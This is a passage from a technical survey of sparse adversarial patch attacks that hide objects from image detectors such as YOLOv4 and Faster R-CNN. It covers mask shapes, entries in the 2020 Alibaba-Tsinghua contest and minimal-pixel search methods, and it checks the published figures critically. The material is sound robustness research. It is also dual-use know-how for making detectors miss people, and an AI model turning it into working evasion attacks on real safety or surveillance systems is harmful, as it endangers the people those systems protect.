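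Xiang and colleagues covered 3% of each image with a compact patch and checked the class that ResNet-50 would assign from each cell alone. On a ten-class image collection, the patch raised the share of misclassified cells from 15.3% to 56.4%, so it affected far more cells than it covered. It also produced extremely large values in some cells, which dominated the average across cells and helped to make 99.1% of the final predictions wrong. A hiding attack probably can't rely on a few dominant values, because it has to lower the score of every box around the object. The number of cells a patch affects may therefore matter more for hiding an object than for fooling a classifier.

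Detectors also resize the image before processing it. In the contest, YOLOv4 enlarged images from 500 to 608 pixels per side, and Faster R-CNN enlarged them to 800. The interpolation blends a one-pixel line with the background on both sides but leaves the inside of a square mostly unchanged.

Spreading the pixels doesn't always help, either. Splitting the 750 pixels into four smaller squares means they touch about 13 cells instead of 7. But when Zhang and colleagues compared four squares with one of the same total area on photographs of people, SSD still found 22.8% of the people with four squares and only 6.2% with one. Four squares worked better against Faster R-CNN, which found 76.4% of the people with four and 85.0% with one. The number of cells touched is therefore at best one of several things that matter.

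### Why two-stage detectors may be harder to fool

Wu and colleagues attribute the resistance of two-stage detectors partly to their finer features. Faster R-CNN's feature map is a quarter of the image's width and height, and YOLOv4's is a thirty-second, so each of Faster R-CNN's cells depends on a smaller area. By the simple count, lines touch about seven times as many cells as the square if cells are 32 pixels wide, but only about three times as many if they are 4 pixels wide. This would make thin patterns most useful against YOLOv4. However, Zhang and colleagues found a much wider gap between squares and grids on two-stage detectors than on one-stage ones. The one-stage detectors missed so many people under either pattern, though, that there was little room for a gap.

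The second part of the explanation fits that result better. In region-of-interest (RoI) pooling, a two-stage detector condenses the features inside each proposed box into a small fixed-size grid, often 7 × 7, before classifying the box. Wu and colleagues argue that all the features in the box contribute equally to the decision, so damage in one place has a limited effect. If each of the 49 pooled cells depended only on its own part of the person's box, a 27-pixel square would touch about five of them, while three lines from top to bottom would touch 21. Pooling would then protect the detector mainly against compact patches.

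Another possible reason is redundancy. Zhang and colleagues note in their workshop paper that Faster R-CNN can still detect objects accurately when an attack disturbs some of its many proposals. But SSD also has thousands of overlapping boxes and is easy to attack, so redundancy can't be the whole explanation.

Wu and colleagues drew their evidence from the contest, where Faster R-CNN reported objects with confidence scores above 0.3 and YOLOv4 only those above 0.5. According to Zhang, Wang and Ruan, fooling Faster R-CNN took more changed pixels because of this low threshold. The threshold can't account for the whole difference, because Zhang and colleagues used 0.5 for both kinds of detector and still found the two-stage ones harder to fool.

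Explanations based on receptive fields also conflict. Wu and colleagues, like Xiang and colleagues, associate large fields with weakness, because a small patch then affects more features. Zhang and colleagues instead associate them with robustness. They found that Mask R-CNN was harder to attack with a transformer as its feature extractor than with ResNet-50, and that DETR was harder to attack than two of its successors. In both cases the more robust detector had larger receptive fields, which they think provide useful context from the rest of the image. Both effects could be real, because a large field exposes a feature to the patch but also includes more clean pixels. The comparison of DETR with its successors doesn't separate these effects, because the models also differ in their training loss.

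### Masks as prior guesses

Because no search can cover all masks, every attack has to favour some of them. Zhang and colleagues describe this preference in Bayesian terms, as a prior probability p(M) for each mask. The attacker looks for the mask and texture that maximise

log p(ȳ | M, t) + log p(M)

without exceeding the pixel limit. The first term is the log of the probability that the detector assigns to the wrong answer ȳ, here "background". The second favours masks that seemed promising before the search began.

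A fixed square or grid puts all the prior probability on a single mask. Every other mask has probability zero and a log probability of minus infinity, so the attacker can only optimise the texture. An unrestricted search has a flat prior, so the log-prior term is the same for every mask and drops out, leaving the attacker an enormous set of masks to search. Zhang and colleagues use a prior between these extremes, a bell-shaped distribution centred on the object's outline. The search can move away from the outline, but the penalty grows as it does.

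The formula mainly puts existing attacks in one framework. A prior can't make the best available attack stronger, since the flat prior already allows every mask. It can only help an imperfect search find a good mask sooner. Even with the outline as a guide, Zhang and colleagues could not rely on gradients to adjust the mask, because the attack has to convert a smooth description of the outline into separate pixels. They sampled pixels at random around the outline instead.

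The reasons for choosing the outline come from earlier research. *What is an object?* (Alexe and colleagues, 2010) listed a closed boundary among the distinctive features of objects. Geirhos and colleagues later found that networks trained to rely more on shape were better at object detection. These findings make outlines a sensible guess, but Geirhos and colleagues also found that ordinary image classifiers rely more on texture, so a standard detector may not mostly use shape even if shape is useful for detection.

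### Testing outside, inside and on the outline

Position matters for classifiers. Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, pasted ready-made patches at positions two pixels apart across photographs. One patch, covering 5% of the image, fooled ResNet-50 on 39% of images at random positions and 46% when placed over the object. For 84% of images, at least one position worked. When they shrank the patch to 0.2% of the image, at least one position still worked for 69% of images, though trying thousands of positions gives an attacker many chances to succeed. Most of the most effective positions were on the object, but they did not include large parts of it.

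To find out whether a detector is especially sensitive near an object's outline, Zhang and colleagues attacked one area of an image at a time. For each area a, they optimised a texture tₐ inside the area's mask Mₐ and measured the "adversarial contribution", the resulting rise in the log probability of the wrong answer:

AC(a) = log p(ȳ | x + tₐMₐ) − log p(ȳ | x)

They then rescaled the results within each image, so that the least effective area scored 0 and the most effective 100%:

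nAC(a) = (AC(a) − min AC) / (max AC − min AC)

If three areas had contributions of 0.2, 0.7 and 2.2, for example, their normalised scores would be 0, 25% and 100%. Zhang and colleagues averaged these scores over areas outside the object, inside it and on its contour, for 500 images and nine detectors. Four of the detectors gave these results:

| Detector | Contour | Inside | Outside |
|---|---|---|---|
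| SSD | 25.75% | 23.58% | 7.64% |
| YOLOv3 | 31.05% | 30.72% | 8.67% |
| Faster R-CNN | 26.77% | 23.46% | 11.49% |
| Mask R-CNN | 27.00% | 22.76% | 11.61% |

On these four detectors, areas inside the object scored two to three and a half times as high as areas outside it. The contour scored higher than the inside by a much smaller margin, 3.31 points on Faster R-CNN and 0.33 on YOLOv3. It came first on all nine detectors, which is unlikely to be pure chance, but its largest lead was under five points. On its own, the experiment modestly supports building an attack around the contour.

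The rescaling also removes the absolute size of the effect, so YOLOv3's higher contour score doesn't mean that attacking the contour harms YOLOv3 more than it harms Mask R-CNN. And because each area was attacked alone, the scores don't measure how well an attack on the whole outline at once would work.

Zhang and colleagues came closer to testing that in the workshop paper, where they compared outlines of body parts with a control pattern of lines running down the middle of each part, which was allowed at least as many pixels. With a limit of 3.5% of the person's area, Faster R-CNN found 38.6% of people behind the centre lines and 13.4% behind the outlines. This difference is much larger than in the area-by-area experiment, but the boundary may not be the only cause. The outline of an arm or leg is about twice as long as its centre line, so at equal area the centre lines must be about twice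 as thick, and they reach fewer cells.

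## The 2020 contest: many attacks under one pixel limit

In 2020 the Chinese company Alibaba and Tsinghua University ran the Alibaba-Tsinghua Adversarial Challenge on Object Detection. Every team had to hide all the objects in the same set of photographs from the same set of detectors, under the same limit on the number of changed pixels. The contest was one of two challenges held alongside that year's CIKM, a conference on information and knowledge management, according to *Proceedings of the CIKM AnalytiCup 2020* (CEUR Workshop Proceedings, 2021). It drew 1,701 teams, and at least five published their methods, each of which distributed the changed pixels differently.

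### The rules

The organisers took about 1,000 photographs from COCO's test images and resized each to 500 × 500 pixels. *DetDak* (FenHua, 2020), the code page of one entry, reproduces the organisers' description of the contest, which mentions 20 object classes. Teams received the weights of two detectors, YOLOv4 and Faster R-CNN. The organisers also scored every altered photograph on two other detectors, which they did not identify.

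Contestants could change at most 5,000 pixels in each photograph, or 2% of the image, and the changed pixels could form at most ten connected regions. They could change each pixel's colour by any amount.

Zhang, Wang and Ruan explain that pixels touching only at a corner counted as connected, so slanting lines needed fewer pixels. A line joining two pixels 30 columns and 40 rows apart needs 41 pixels, including both ends. If pixels had to share an edge, it would need at least 71.

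The cap of ten regions applied to the whole picture, however many objects it contained. Suppose a street scene shows 20 pedestrians, each with a bounding box of 50 × 125 pixels. A cross one pixel thick over each pedestrian takes 174 pixels, and the total of 3,480 is well within the pixel limit. But unless some of the crosses touch, they form 20 regions. The attacker then has to use more pixels to join crosses with lines, or leave half the pedestrians without a cross.

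### What the score rewarded

For each image and each detector, the score was

S = (2 − p/5000) × (1 − min(b, b′)/b)

where p is the number of changed pixels, b the number of boxes the detector reports on the original image, and b′ the number it reports on the altered one. The right-hand factor is the share of boxes removed, and the minimum keeps it from going negative if an attack creates boxes. The left-hand factor falls from almost 2, for a handful of pixels, to 1 at the limit. Over 1,000 images a team could earn just under 2,000 points per detector, and just under 8,000 in total.

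Hiding 80% of the boxes by changing 0.5% of the image scores 1.75 × 0.8 = 1.4, the same as hiding all of them by changing 1.2%. It could therefore make sense to leave an object detected if it is hard to hide. If an attack has removed nine out of ten boxes with 1,000 pixels, it scores 1.62, and removing the last box improves the score only if it takes fewer than 900 additional pixels. This trade-off doesn't arise when an image has a single box, because hiding it with all 5,000 pixels still scores 1, while failing to hide it scores 0.

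Halving the number of changed pixels also raised the score less as attacks became sparser. For a fully successful attack, going from 2% of the image to 1% raised the score from 1 to 1.5, but going from 0.2% to 0.1% raised it only from 1.9 to 1.95.

The formula counts boxes regardless of their labels or positions. An attack that changed a pedestrian's label to "teddy bear" therefore gained nothing. If a detector reports five objects, and an attack hides three of them but creates two false boxes elsewhere, the total falls to four and the attack gets credit for removing 20%.

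All four detectors were run on the same altered image, so the penalty for each changed pixel also applied four times. If changing 500 more pixels hid the last few objects from Faster R-CNN but made no difference to the other three detectors, the left-hand factor would still fall by 0.1 for all four. This would lower the score for each of the other three from which the attack was already hiding objects.

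### The winner's lines

The winning entry, *Efficient Warm Restart Adversarial Attack for Object Detection* (Liu, Zhu and Huang, 2020), built its mask during the attack. It computed the gradient of a loss on both known detectors, took the k pixels where the gradient was largest, joined them with lines and changed their colours. It then fed the altered image back into the detectors, computed new gradients and chose pixels again. It stopped after a set number of rounds, such as ten, or when the score stopped rising, and kept the best image.

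The repeats, which the team calls warm restarts, address a problem it noticed in early tests. At first the loss changes a lot for some objects in a picture and barely at all for others, so a single selection of pixels would go mostly to the objects that respond early. Selecting again later adds pixels for the rest. It also partly compensates for the weakness of gradients as a guide to the mask, because each new gradient is computed on the current altered image instead of the original.

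To join the pixels, Liu, Zhu and Huang picked one at random, drew a line from it to the nearest remaining pixel, set it aside, and repeated this with those that were left. This links all the pixels using fairly few extra ones, though the random order means the network isn't necessarily the shortest possible.

Their loss concentrated on boxes close to the detection threshold. For YOLOv4, which reported boxes with a confidence above 0.5, a candidate box between 0.4 and 0.5 had a weight of 10, and one below 0.2 had a weight of 0.01. A box at 0.45 therefore had a thousand times the weight of a box at 0.1 in the choice of pixels. For Faster R-CNN, they used the same weights with lower cut-offs to match its threshold of 0.3.

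The last component was meant to help with the two unidentified detectors. Its settings depended on each image's combined score on the two known detectors, which could approach 4. A score above 3.3 meant that few pixels were enough (fewer than 1,750 if every box had disappeared from both detectors). For those images, the team set k to 10 pixels and left out any connecting line longer than 100 pixels. For images that scored below 3, it set k to 35 pixels and allowed lines of up to 500. Leaving out a line splits the mask into separate regions, and the rules allowed up to ten.

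This adjustment raised the total from about 3,560 to 3,761, the winning score. The team also reports totals of just over 2,500 when it optimised the images on YOLOv4 alone and just over 2,600 with Faster R-CNN alone. One detector can contribute at most 2,000, so if these totals cover all four detectors, as the 3,761 does, the images made for YOLOv4 earned at least 500 points on the other three. Liu, Zhu and Huang did not test their lines against any other shape, so their results don't show how much the lines contributed.

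### Stars, grids and crosses

Wu and colleagues came second according to their paper on DPAttack, and third according to their code page. They chose the shapes beforehand, a four-pointed star and several grids, and fitted them to the detected objects. The published code makes the star, as well as grids with one, two or three lines in each direction, and a separate program then combines the results.

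A grid of n lines each way, one pixel thick, across a box of width w and height h changes

n(w + h) − n²

pixels, where the subtraction avoids counting the crossings twice. For the person with a box of 100 × 250 pixels, alone in the picture, this gives:

| Grid | Pixels | Image share | Score if the person disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 349 | 0.14% | 1.93 |
| 2 × 2 | 696 | 0.28% | 1.86 |
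| 3 × 3 | 1,041 | 0.42% | 1.79 |
| 4 × 4 | 1,384 | 0.55% | 1.72 |

Under this scoring rule, the denser grids lowered the score only slightly. Over many such pictures, a 4 × 4 grid that always worked would score higher than a 1 × 1 grid that failed in more than about 11% of them. But in crowded pictures, every object needs its own grid, so the total quickly approaches 5,000 pixels.

Wu and colleagues tested grids from 1 × 1 to 4 × 4 on both known detectors, but their published scores don't agree with the contest's formula. They report that the 2 × 2 grid removed every box on YOLOv4 while changing an average of 0.87% of the image, or 2,175 pixels. The score should therefore be 2 − 0.435 = 1.565 per image, or about 1,565 over 1,000 images, but their table gives 1,457.

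Differences between images can't explain the 108-point gap. When every box disappears, the score falls linearly with the number of changed pixels, so the average score depends only on the average number of pixels. A total of 1,457 would correspond to an average of 1.09% of the image, or to 0.87% if about 70 of the 1,000 images had scored nothing, for instance because they broke the ten-region cap. The success rates and the scores may also come from different sets of images. The paper gives no reason for the gap, and the other grids that removed every box also score below what the formula predicts. The table is therefore weak evidence for choosing between grids of different density, because the gap is as large as the expected difference between, say, a 2 × 2 and a 3 × 3 grid.

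Bao, who came fourth, used a cross centred on each object's bounding box. Bao reasoned that detectors learn to assign objects to boxes centred near them, and that NMS, which removes duplicate boxes, tends to delete those that lie off-centre. Bao rejected squares and circles as too concentrated for such a tight pixel limit, and varied the thickness of the cross with the number of objects in the image. Bao expected thinner crosses to work better because they reach further, and writes that experiments confirmed this, but gives no figures for different thicknesses.

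The crosses scored 1,610 on YOLOv4, 1,174 on Faster R-CNN and 356 on the two unidentified detectors combined. The YOLOv4 score averages 1.61 per image, so the crosses changed at most 0.78% of the image on average, even if they hid every object from that detector. Faster R-CNN received the same images. If all the images had about the same number of changed pixels, the crosses removed between 59% and 73% of Faster R-CNN's boxes, but only about a tenth of the unidentified pair's boxes.

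That fits Bao's account of the optimisation. Against Faster R-CNN, Bao first tried to remove every box in the image by repeatedly suppressing the most confident one. This rarely succeeded, which Bao blames on the rough choice of position. Bao then lowered the average confidence over all boxes to remove as many as possible. Most of those 1,174 points would probably have been lost under a rule that gave credit only for removing every box in an image.

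Huang and colleagues later listed DPAttack's scores on the same two detectors as 1.563 and 1.436 per image, or 1,563 and 1,436 over the whole set. Bao's crosses did slightly better on YOLOv4 and much worse on Faster R-CNN. A cross is a grid with one line each way, so Faster R-CNN might require a denser pattern. But DPAttack also focused more on the boxes that had survived so far, which could also explain the result.

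### Squares with holes

Only one of the five teams published a comparison between solid squares and a thinner pattern. Zhao, Yan and Wei (2020), who finished seventh, began in *Object Hider* with ordinary square patches and chose where to put them in two ways. The first used a heatmap, built from the gradients inside the detectors, that marks the regions that matter most for the boxes. For the second, they attacked each detector separately with faint noise, found the squares where the noise was strongest, and kept those that ranked highest across all the detectors. This second method also used a third detector, EfficientDet.

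Next they cut holes in the squares, leaving grids, and for each image combined results from three degrees of sparsity. Finally they added patches of three sizes (20, 50 and 70 pixels), because a single size suited only some of the images. These are their totals on the two known detectors:

| Patches | Placed by heatmap | Placed by vote |
|---|---|---|
| Solid squares | 1,390 | 1,507 |
| Gridded squares | 1,936 | 2,400 |
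| Gridded squares in several sizes | 2,713 | 3,071 |

Replacing solid squares with grids raised the score by 39% with the heatmap and by 59% with the vote, but the grids may have scored higher only because they used fewer pixels, without hiding any more objects. Suppose the solid squares used the full 5,000 pixels, so that the left-hand factor of the score was 1. If the sparsity settings of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 that Zhao and colleagues give are the shares of pixels they cut out, the grids used between 1,500 and 2,500 pixels, and the factor rose to between 1.5 and 1.7. That alone would raise the score by 50% to 70% with the same objects hidden. The higher scores therefore aren't evidence that a grid hides more than a square with the same number of pixels, though an attacker could still use the finding that at least half of each square was unnecessary.

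Keeping the best result for each image inflates the gain a little further. A team that tries three grids per image and keeps the best will score higher than a team that tries one, even if none of the three is better on average. The same applies to the three sizes.

### A rule that erases lines

Zhang, Wang and Ruan finished 17th with an automatic method for finding a mask. They added random noise to several copies of the image, averaged the gradients, and kept the pixels whose average was well above the mean for that image. These pixels were scattered and usually broke both limits. The team then applied a "half-neighbour" rule, which puts a pixel in the new mask if at least half of the pixels around it were in the old one. They ran this with large neighbourhoods first and smaller ones later, always followed by a pass over the nearest eight neighbours. If the mask still broke a limit, they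 raised the threshold for the first selection and started again.

The rule reduces the number of regions by removing isolated dots and filling small gaps. It also erases thin lines, so this method was bound to produce blobs, whatever the gradients suggested. A pixel in the middle of a straight line one pixel thick has two changed neighbours out of eight, so the rule discards it. A line two pixels thick survives with the smallest neighbourhood, where such a pixel has five changed neighbours out of eight, but not with a neighbourhood of 5 × 5 pixels, where the line fills only 10 of the 25 places.

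In a trial on 100 images, the team gradually raised its own pixel limit. Faster R-CNN's part of the score rose with the limit, while YOLOv4's only fluctuated. For the contest, the team ran the attack for 800 steps on each image under several limits and submitted the version that scored best on these two known detectors. It also flipped and cropped the images during optimisation to make the attack depend less on the details of those detectors. Its final score was 2,414.87.

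After the contest, Zhang, Wang and Ruan reviewed the other leading entries and concluded that linear patches affected the detectors more than blocky ones did, and with fewer pixels. This conclusion has some weight because it goes against their own method, but it is an impression from reading, and they present no measurements for it. The entries also differed in their losses, number of steps and ways of choosing pixels.

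One team added that location seemed less important than shape. Zhao and colleagues call location crucial, but their own totals fit the first view better. Switching from the heatmap to the vote improved the score by 8% to 24%, less than the grids did. But both methods look for good positions, so comparing them with random placement might have shown a larger effect.

### Totals that don't add up the same detectors

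The published totals are not directly comparable. Object Hider's 3,071 points cover two detectors, while the winner's 3,761 and the half-neighbour masks' 2,415 each cover four.

| Place | Entry | Mask | Total on the two known detectors | Total on all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Liu, Zhu and Huang | Selected pixels joined by lines | not published | 3,761 |
| 2 | Wu and colleagues | Stars and grids | 2,999 | not published |
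| 4 | Bao | Crosses | 2,784 | 3,140 |
| 7 | Zhao and colleagues | Gridded squares | 3,071 | not published |
| 17 | Zhang, Wang and Ruan | Half-neighbour blobs | not published | 2,415 |

The total for Wu and colleagues is the one Huang and colleagues list, and Bao's totals are sums of the separate scores. Scores could approach at most 4,000 on two detectors and 8,000 on four, so the winner earned 47% of the maximum, while Object Hider earned 77% of a different, easier maximum.

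Object Hider has the highest total in the column for the known detectors but finished behind Bao, whose total across all four detectors was 3,140. If Zhao and colleagues submitted the images that scored 3,071 on the known detectors, the two unidentified detectors added fewer than 69 points, compared with 356 for Bao's crosses. That would be surprising for a method designed to transfer between detectors. Huang and colleagues give Object Hider's score as 2.760 per image, or 2,760 in total, without explaining the difference. With that figure, the ranking of the three entries on the known detectors matches their final places. The 3,071 may therefore come from a different, perhaps later, version than the one that competed.

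### From a ranking to an explanation

With 1,701 teams, the contest was a good way to find out what works under one particular rule. Teams with quite different methods arrived at thin, extended masks, and the winner did so by linking pixels chosen using gradients, without deciding on a line pattern in advance. The rule favored these masks because it penalized every changed pixel, which discouraged solid squares, and capped the number of regions, which ruled out scattered dots, leaving lines as the obvious choice. Without the cap, teams might have preferred a different shape, since Huang and colleagues later scored 3.15 per image on the contest's images with ten regions and 3.57 with no limit on regions.

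The ranking doesn't show why one entry beat another, because no two entries differed only in the mask. Isolating the effect of shape would require changing only M while keeping the loss, the optimiser, the number of steps and the number of attempts the same. None of the five teams published such a test at a fixed number of pixels.

The limit of 2% of the image is also a poor measure of how much of each object the attacks had to repaint, because it is so loose for small objects. A year later, Zhang and colleagues tested DPAttack's grid outside the contest, limiting the grid's area to a fixed share of the object's area.

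## Searches for the fewest pixels that hide an object

An attacker can also set aside the contest's pixel limit and search for the fewest pixels that hide the object in each image. The search can start with more changed pixels than necessary and restore them until the object is about to reappear, or start with a few and add more until it disappears. Researchers first developed both approaches for image classifiers, where an attack has only one label to change.

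### Restoring the least useful pixels

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, used an attack that changes the label while keeping the L2 norm of the change small. They first let it alter every pixel. After each success, they excluded the pixel that had contributed least and ran the attack again on the rest, until it could no longer change the label.

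To estimate a pixel's contribution, they multiplied its change, δᵢ, by gᵢ, the gradient of the attack's loss at that pixel in the altered image. Suppose pixel A has changed by 0.8 and has a gradient of 0.01, while pixel B has changed by 0.1 and has a gradient of 0.5. Their contributions are 0.008 and 0.05, so they would remove A first, even though its colour changed eight times as much as B's. A simpler rule, removing the pixel with the smallest change, left them with 1.5 times as many altered pixels.

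When the target label was chosen at random, the search had to change an average of 16 pixels on MNIST (small images of handwritten digits) and 13 on CIFAR-10 (32 × 32 pixel photographs). JSMA, an older method that starts with no pixels selected and adds them, had to change 45 and 58 in the better of its two versions.

Carlini and Wagner call their result "minimal (but possibly not minimum)", meaning that no pixel can be removed from the final set, but a smaller set may exist. Suppose changing pixels A and B is enough to change the label, and so is changing C, D and E. If the search removes A early because A contributed little at that stage, it ends with C, D and E. It can't go back to the smaller set because it never restores a pixel it has removed.

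It is also slow on large images. Removing one pixel per round, the attack would need 14,250 rounds to get from the 15,000 pixels of the example person's silhouette to 750, and each round has its own optimisation. Starting each round from the previous solution saves much of the computation, but the attack was still substantially slower on the larger photographs of ImageNet than on the small images.

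Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, let pixels return. In their PGD₀ attack, the attacker fixes the number of pixels, k, and repeats two operations. A gradient step first changes the colours of all the pixels. The attack then keeps the k pixels with the largest "gain" and restores all the others. The gain of pixel i is

φᵢ = Σ (yᵢ − xᵢ)² − Σ (yᵢ − zᵢ)²

where x is the original colour, y the colour after the gradient step, z the same colour clipped to the valid range, and the sums run over the three colour channels. In a greyscale image, a pixel that goes from 0.5 to 0.9 has a gain of 0.16. One that goes from 0.95 to 1.35 has to be clipped to 1, so its gain is 0.16 − 0.1225 = 0.0375. It was almost white already and had little room to change.

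The gain measures how far a pixel has moved from its original colour, but PGD₀ never tests the effect of undoing that change. A restored pixel starts again from its original colour, so to be selected again it has to move further in one step than the least-changed kept pixel has moved in total. Unless the steps are large, PGD₀ may therefore keep the pixels it selected early.

PGD₀ doesn't look for a minimum by itself, so the attacker has to run it with several values of k. Croce and Hein also proposed CornerSearch, which raises k until the label changes. It first tries every pixel on its own in each of eight extreme colours (red, green and blue each fully on or off) and ranks the results. It then combines changes drawn mostly from the top of the ranking. *Sparse-RS* (2020) puts the first stage at 401,408 queries for an image of 224 × 224 pixels. A 500 × 500 image would need two million.

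### SparseFool on a detector

*SparseFool* avoids most of this work by treating the boundary between two labels as flat near the image. With a flat boundary, the score is a weighted sum of pixel values, so the attacker can change the values with the largest weights first. The boundary isn't flat, so the search repeats the approximation after each change to the image. According to *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022), SparseFool needed to change an average of 0.21% of the pixels on ImageNet and took about seven seconds per image. Changing the same number of randomly chosen values fooled the classifiers far less often.

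*Category-wise Attack* adapted SparseFool to CenterNet, a detector that produces a heatmap for each class and places an object wherever the heatmap has a peak. Lowering the peak was not enough, because sometimes a neighbouring point became the new peak and produced nearly the same box. In other cases, new peaks appeared in the upper and lower halves of a person, and the detector still detected a person there. The attack therefore targets every point of the heatmap with a score above 0.1, including points that don't currently produce a box.

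The sparse attack starts with the class that has the highest total score. It first uses a dense attack to find an altered image just across the boundary for all the targeted points of that class. SparseFool's solver then looks for a sparser change that crosses the same boundary, which it approximates as flat. The sparse attack removes the points it has successfully attacked from the list and continues with those that remain, in this class or the next.

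On average, the attack changed between 0.22% and 0.65% of the image, depending on the network and the dataset. But in the paper's 18 pictured examples, it changed between 2.00% and 11.72% of the pixels, and even the lowest of these figures is three times the highest average. The examples may be unusually difficult images, but the paper doesn't explain the difference, so the averages are weak evidence of how few pixels CenterNet requires.

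They also measure success by how far mAP fell, which was 86% to 92%, rather than by whether objects were hidden. The attack pushes each heatmap point towards any wrong class. The search took between 20 and 216 seconds per image, while a dense attack from the same paper took at most 2.4 seconds.

### Adding and pruning in RPAttack

Huang and colleagues designed RPAttack to hide objects by removing every box that YOLOv4 and Faster R-CNN report. The attack both adds and removes pixels as it runs.

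Huang and colleagues begin their search with a trial attack that may change any pixel inside the detected boxes. The attack continues until neither detector finds anything, and the program adds up the gradients from all the steps. They use this cumulative map to identify the important pixels because they found that the gradient at any single step was unreliable. They then discard the trial image and return to the original.

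Next, they divide each object's box into square cells and add up the absolute gradients in each cell. The five cells with the highest totals become the first patches. The attack changes only a grid of lines within each patch, because grids had needed the fewest pixels in the team's experiments.

From there, the attack optimises the colours in small steps. Every 100 steps, if a detector still reports any box, the program adds a patch where the gradient is strongest, up to a maximum number of patches. Once the number of remaining boxes has equalled its lowest value so far 25 times, the program begins pruning, which restores every pixel whose colour has changed by less than a third of the average change.

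Pruning during the attack gives the remaining pixels time to make up for the loss. If the program pruned only at the end, some of them might not have changed enough to hide the object on their own. But RPAttack judges pixels by the size of their change. The same rule made Carlini and Wagner's attack on classifiers need 50% more pixels, so RPAttack may be restoring some of the wrong ones.

After the main search, a final pass removes changed pixels that have no effect on the outcome. On VOC 2007, this pass cut the average share of the image changed from 0.45% to 0.32%, a reduction of more than a quarter, and every object stayed hidden from both detectors.

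Huang and colleagues tested the parts of their method on the images that contain sheep. The table shows the share of boxes each version removed, with and without the contest's limit of ten connected regions.

| Choice of pixels | YOLOv4, no limit on regions | Faster R-CNN, no limit | YOLOv4, at most ten | Faster R-CNN, at most ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 98.5% | 87.7% | 87.4% | 60.4% |
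| Centres of the boxes | 98.0% | 72.9% | 98.7% | 81.6% |
| Cumulative gradient map | 94.3% | 89.2% | 98.9% | 95.0% |
| Gradient map, then adding and pruning | 100% | 100% | 99.6% | 98.3% |

The first three versions changed the full 2% of the image. With no limit on the number of regions, random pixels did much better on Faster R-CNN than pixels at the box centres. They came within two points of the gradient map on that detector and beat it on YOLOv4. Spreading the pixels out seems to have helped about as much as choosing them carefully. With at most ten regions, random placement did worst, probably because a few randomly placed patches can miss the sheep or cover only one of several.

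The centre and gradient versions removed more boxes with the limit on regions than without it. A limit can't make the best possible attack stronger, so the fixed masks used without the limit must have been well short of the best available.

Adding and pruning affected the area most. Without the limit, the full search removed every box with about a sixth of the pixels that the fixed masks used. Another component, meant to balance the two detectors' gradients, changed the full search's results by at most 0.1 percentage points. As printed, its formula gives a detector extra weight only if the attack has increased the number of boxes that detector outputs, which would explain the small effect.

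### Rectangles that can shrink

RPAttack adds and removes pixels by fixed rules because gradients can't turn a mask value of 0 into 1. *You Cannot Easily Catch Me* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2021) lets gradients resize and move the patches. Its mask is made of ten rectangles, each described by its centre, width and height. At the edge of an ordinary rectangle, the mask jumps from 1 to 0, so a tiny shift gives no useful gradient. The method replaces this edge with part of a cosine curve that falls smoothly from 1 to 0.

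The attack then minimises

L = L_attack + λ₁ · L_area + λ₂ · L_texture

L_attack is the detector's score for the object's class, summed over the boxes that could detect it, with more weight on those closest to the true box. L_area is the total area of the rectangles, and L_texture penalises strong colour changes. The program alternates between updating the rectangles and the colours. It raises both λ values slightly after each round, so large areas are penalised more and more, and some of the ten rectangles shrink to nothing.

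They mainly aimed to evade a separate network trained to recognise patched images, so they wanted small patches with inconspicuous colours. They defined two attacks. The "classification attack" succeeds if no box of the correct class overlaps the person at all, whether the detector misses the person or labels them as something else, such as a teddy bear. The "localization attack" succeeds if every box of the correct class has an IoU below 0.5 with the true box.

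For comparison, they placed patches at fixed positions and enlarged them until the attack succeeded. For the first task, the table gives the average area as a percentage of the object's area, across 1,454 COCO photographs of large, unobstructed people.

| Patches | SSD | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN | Mask R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in the corner of the image | 39.07% | 43.89% | 96.70% | 97.42% |
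| One in the centre of the person | 7.17% | 8.17% | 18.57% | 21.01% |
| Two, in the upper and lower halves | 8.89% | 8.42% | 14.72% | 16.58% |
| Four, one in each quarter | 9.59% | 6.96% | 12.82% | 15.81% |
| Seven, on the limbs and abdomen | 8.61% | 5.74% | 10.12% | 11.40% |
| Searched rectangles | 6.39% | 5.61% | 9.36% | 9.70% |

The searched rectangles needed the least area on all four detectors. They roughly halved the area of a single central patch on the two-stage detectors, but the difference from the seven fixed patches was small, and on YOLOv3 it was only 0.13 points. Several smaller patches generally needed less area than one large patch, except on SSD. The rows also differ in their loss functions, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of shape.

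The loss function alone made a large difference. When Zhu and colleagues kept the movable rectangles but attacked only the highest-scoring box, the area needed on Mask R-CNN rose from 9.70% to 19.99%. Giving all the boxes equal weight required an area of 14.49%. In a study that compares two shapes using different losses, an effect this large could easily look like an effect of shape.

The percentages are also ambiguous, because Zhu and colleagues divide by the "object area" without saying whether this means the silhouette or the box. For the example person, whose silhouette fills 60% of the box, 9.36% of the box would be 15.6% of the silhouette.

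Because the rectangles have soft edges, the attack can also change more pixels than the area penalty counts. A rectangle with a nominal width of 20 pixels has full strength over the middle 10 and fades out over another 10 on each side, so it touches pixels across a width of 30. If its height is also 20, the penalty counts 400 pixels, while the attack can change up to 900. If the published ratios use the same nominal area as the penalty, the actual pixel counts could be up to 2.25 times as high.

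The localisation task shows that the search can end with a patch well above the minimum size. A patch that leaves a person with no overlapping box of the correct class, as the first task requires, also succeeds at localisation, which only requires that no such box has an IoU above 0.5. The smallest patch for localisation therefore can't be larger than the smallest for the first task. Yet on Faster R-CNN the search needed 13.85% of the object's area for localisation and 9.36% for the first task. For localisation, it looked for patches that would push the boxes sideways and missed smaller ones that would have removed them.

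### Growing a patch without gradients

All of these detector attacks use gradients. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, June 2026) presents PatchBandit, a search that uses only the detector's output. It starts with a small square patch. In each iteration it picks a position, favouring places with features that have worked well so far, such as closeness to an object. It tries several random variations of the colours there and shifts the patch's colours towards the ones that lowered the score most. If the score stops falling for a set number of iterations, it enlarges the patch.

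The target is the class that the detector reports with the highest confidence in the original image. The attack succeeds if that class's highest score falls by at least 0.25 and ends at 0.10 or lower. The success rates therefore include relabelled objects as well as hidden ones. In one of the paper's examples, the detector reports a boat as a cat with a confidence of 0.92.

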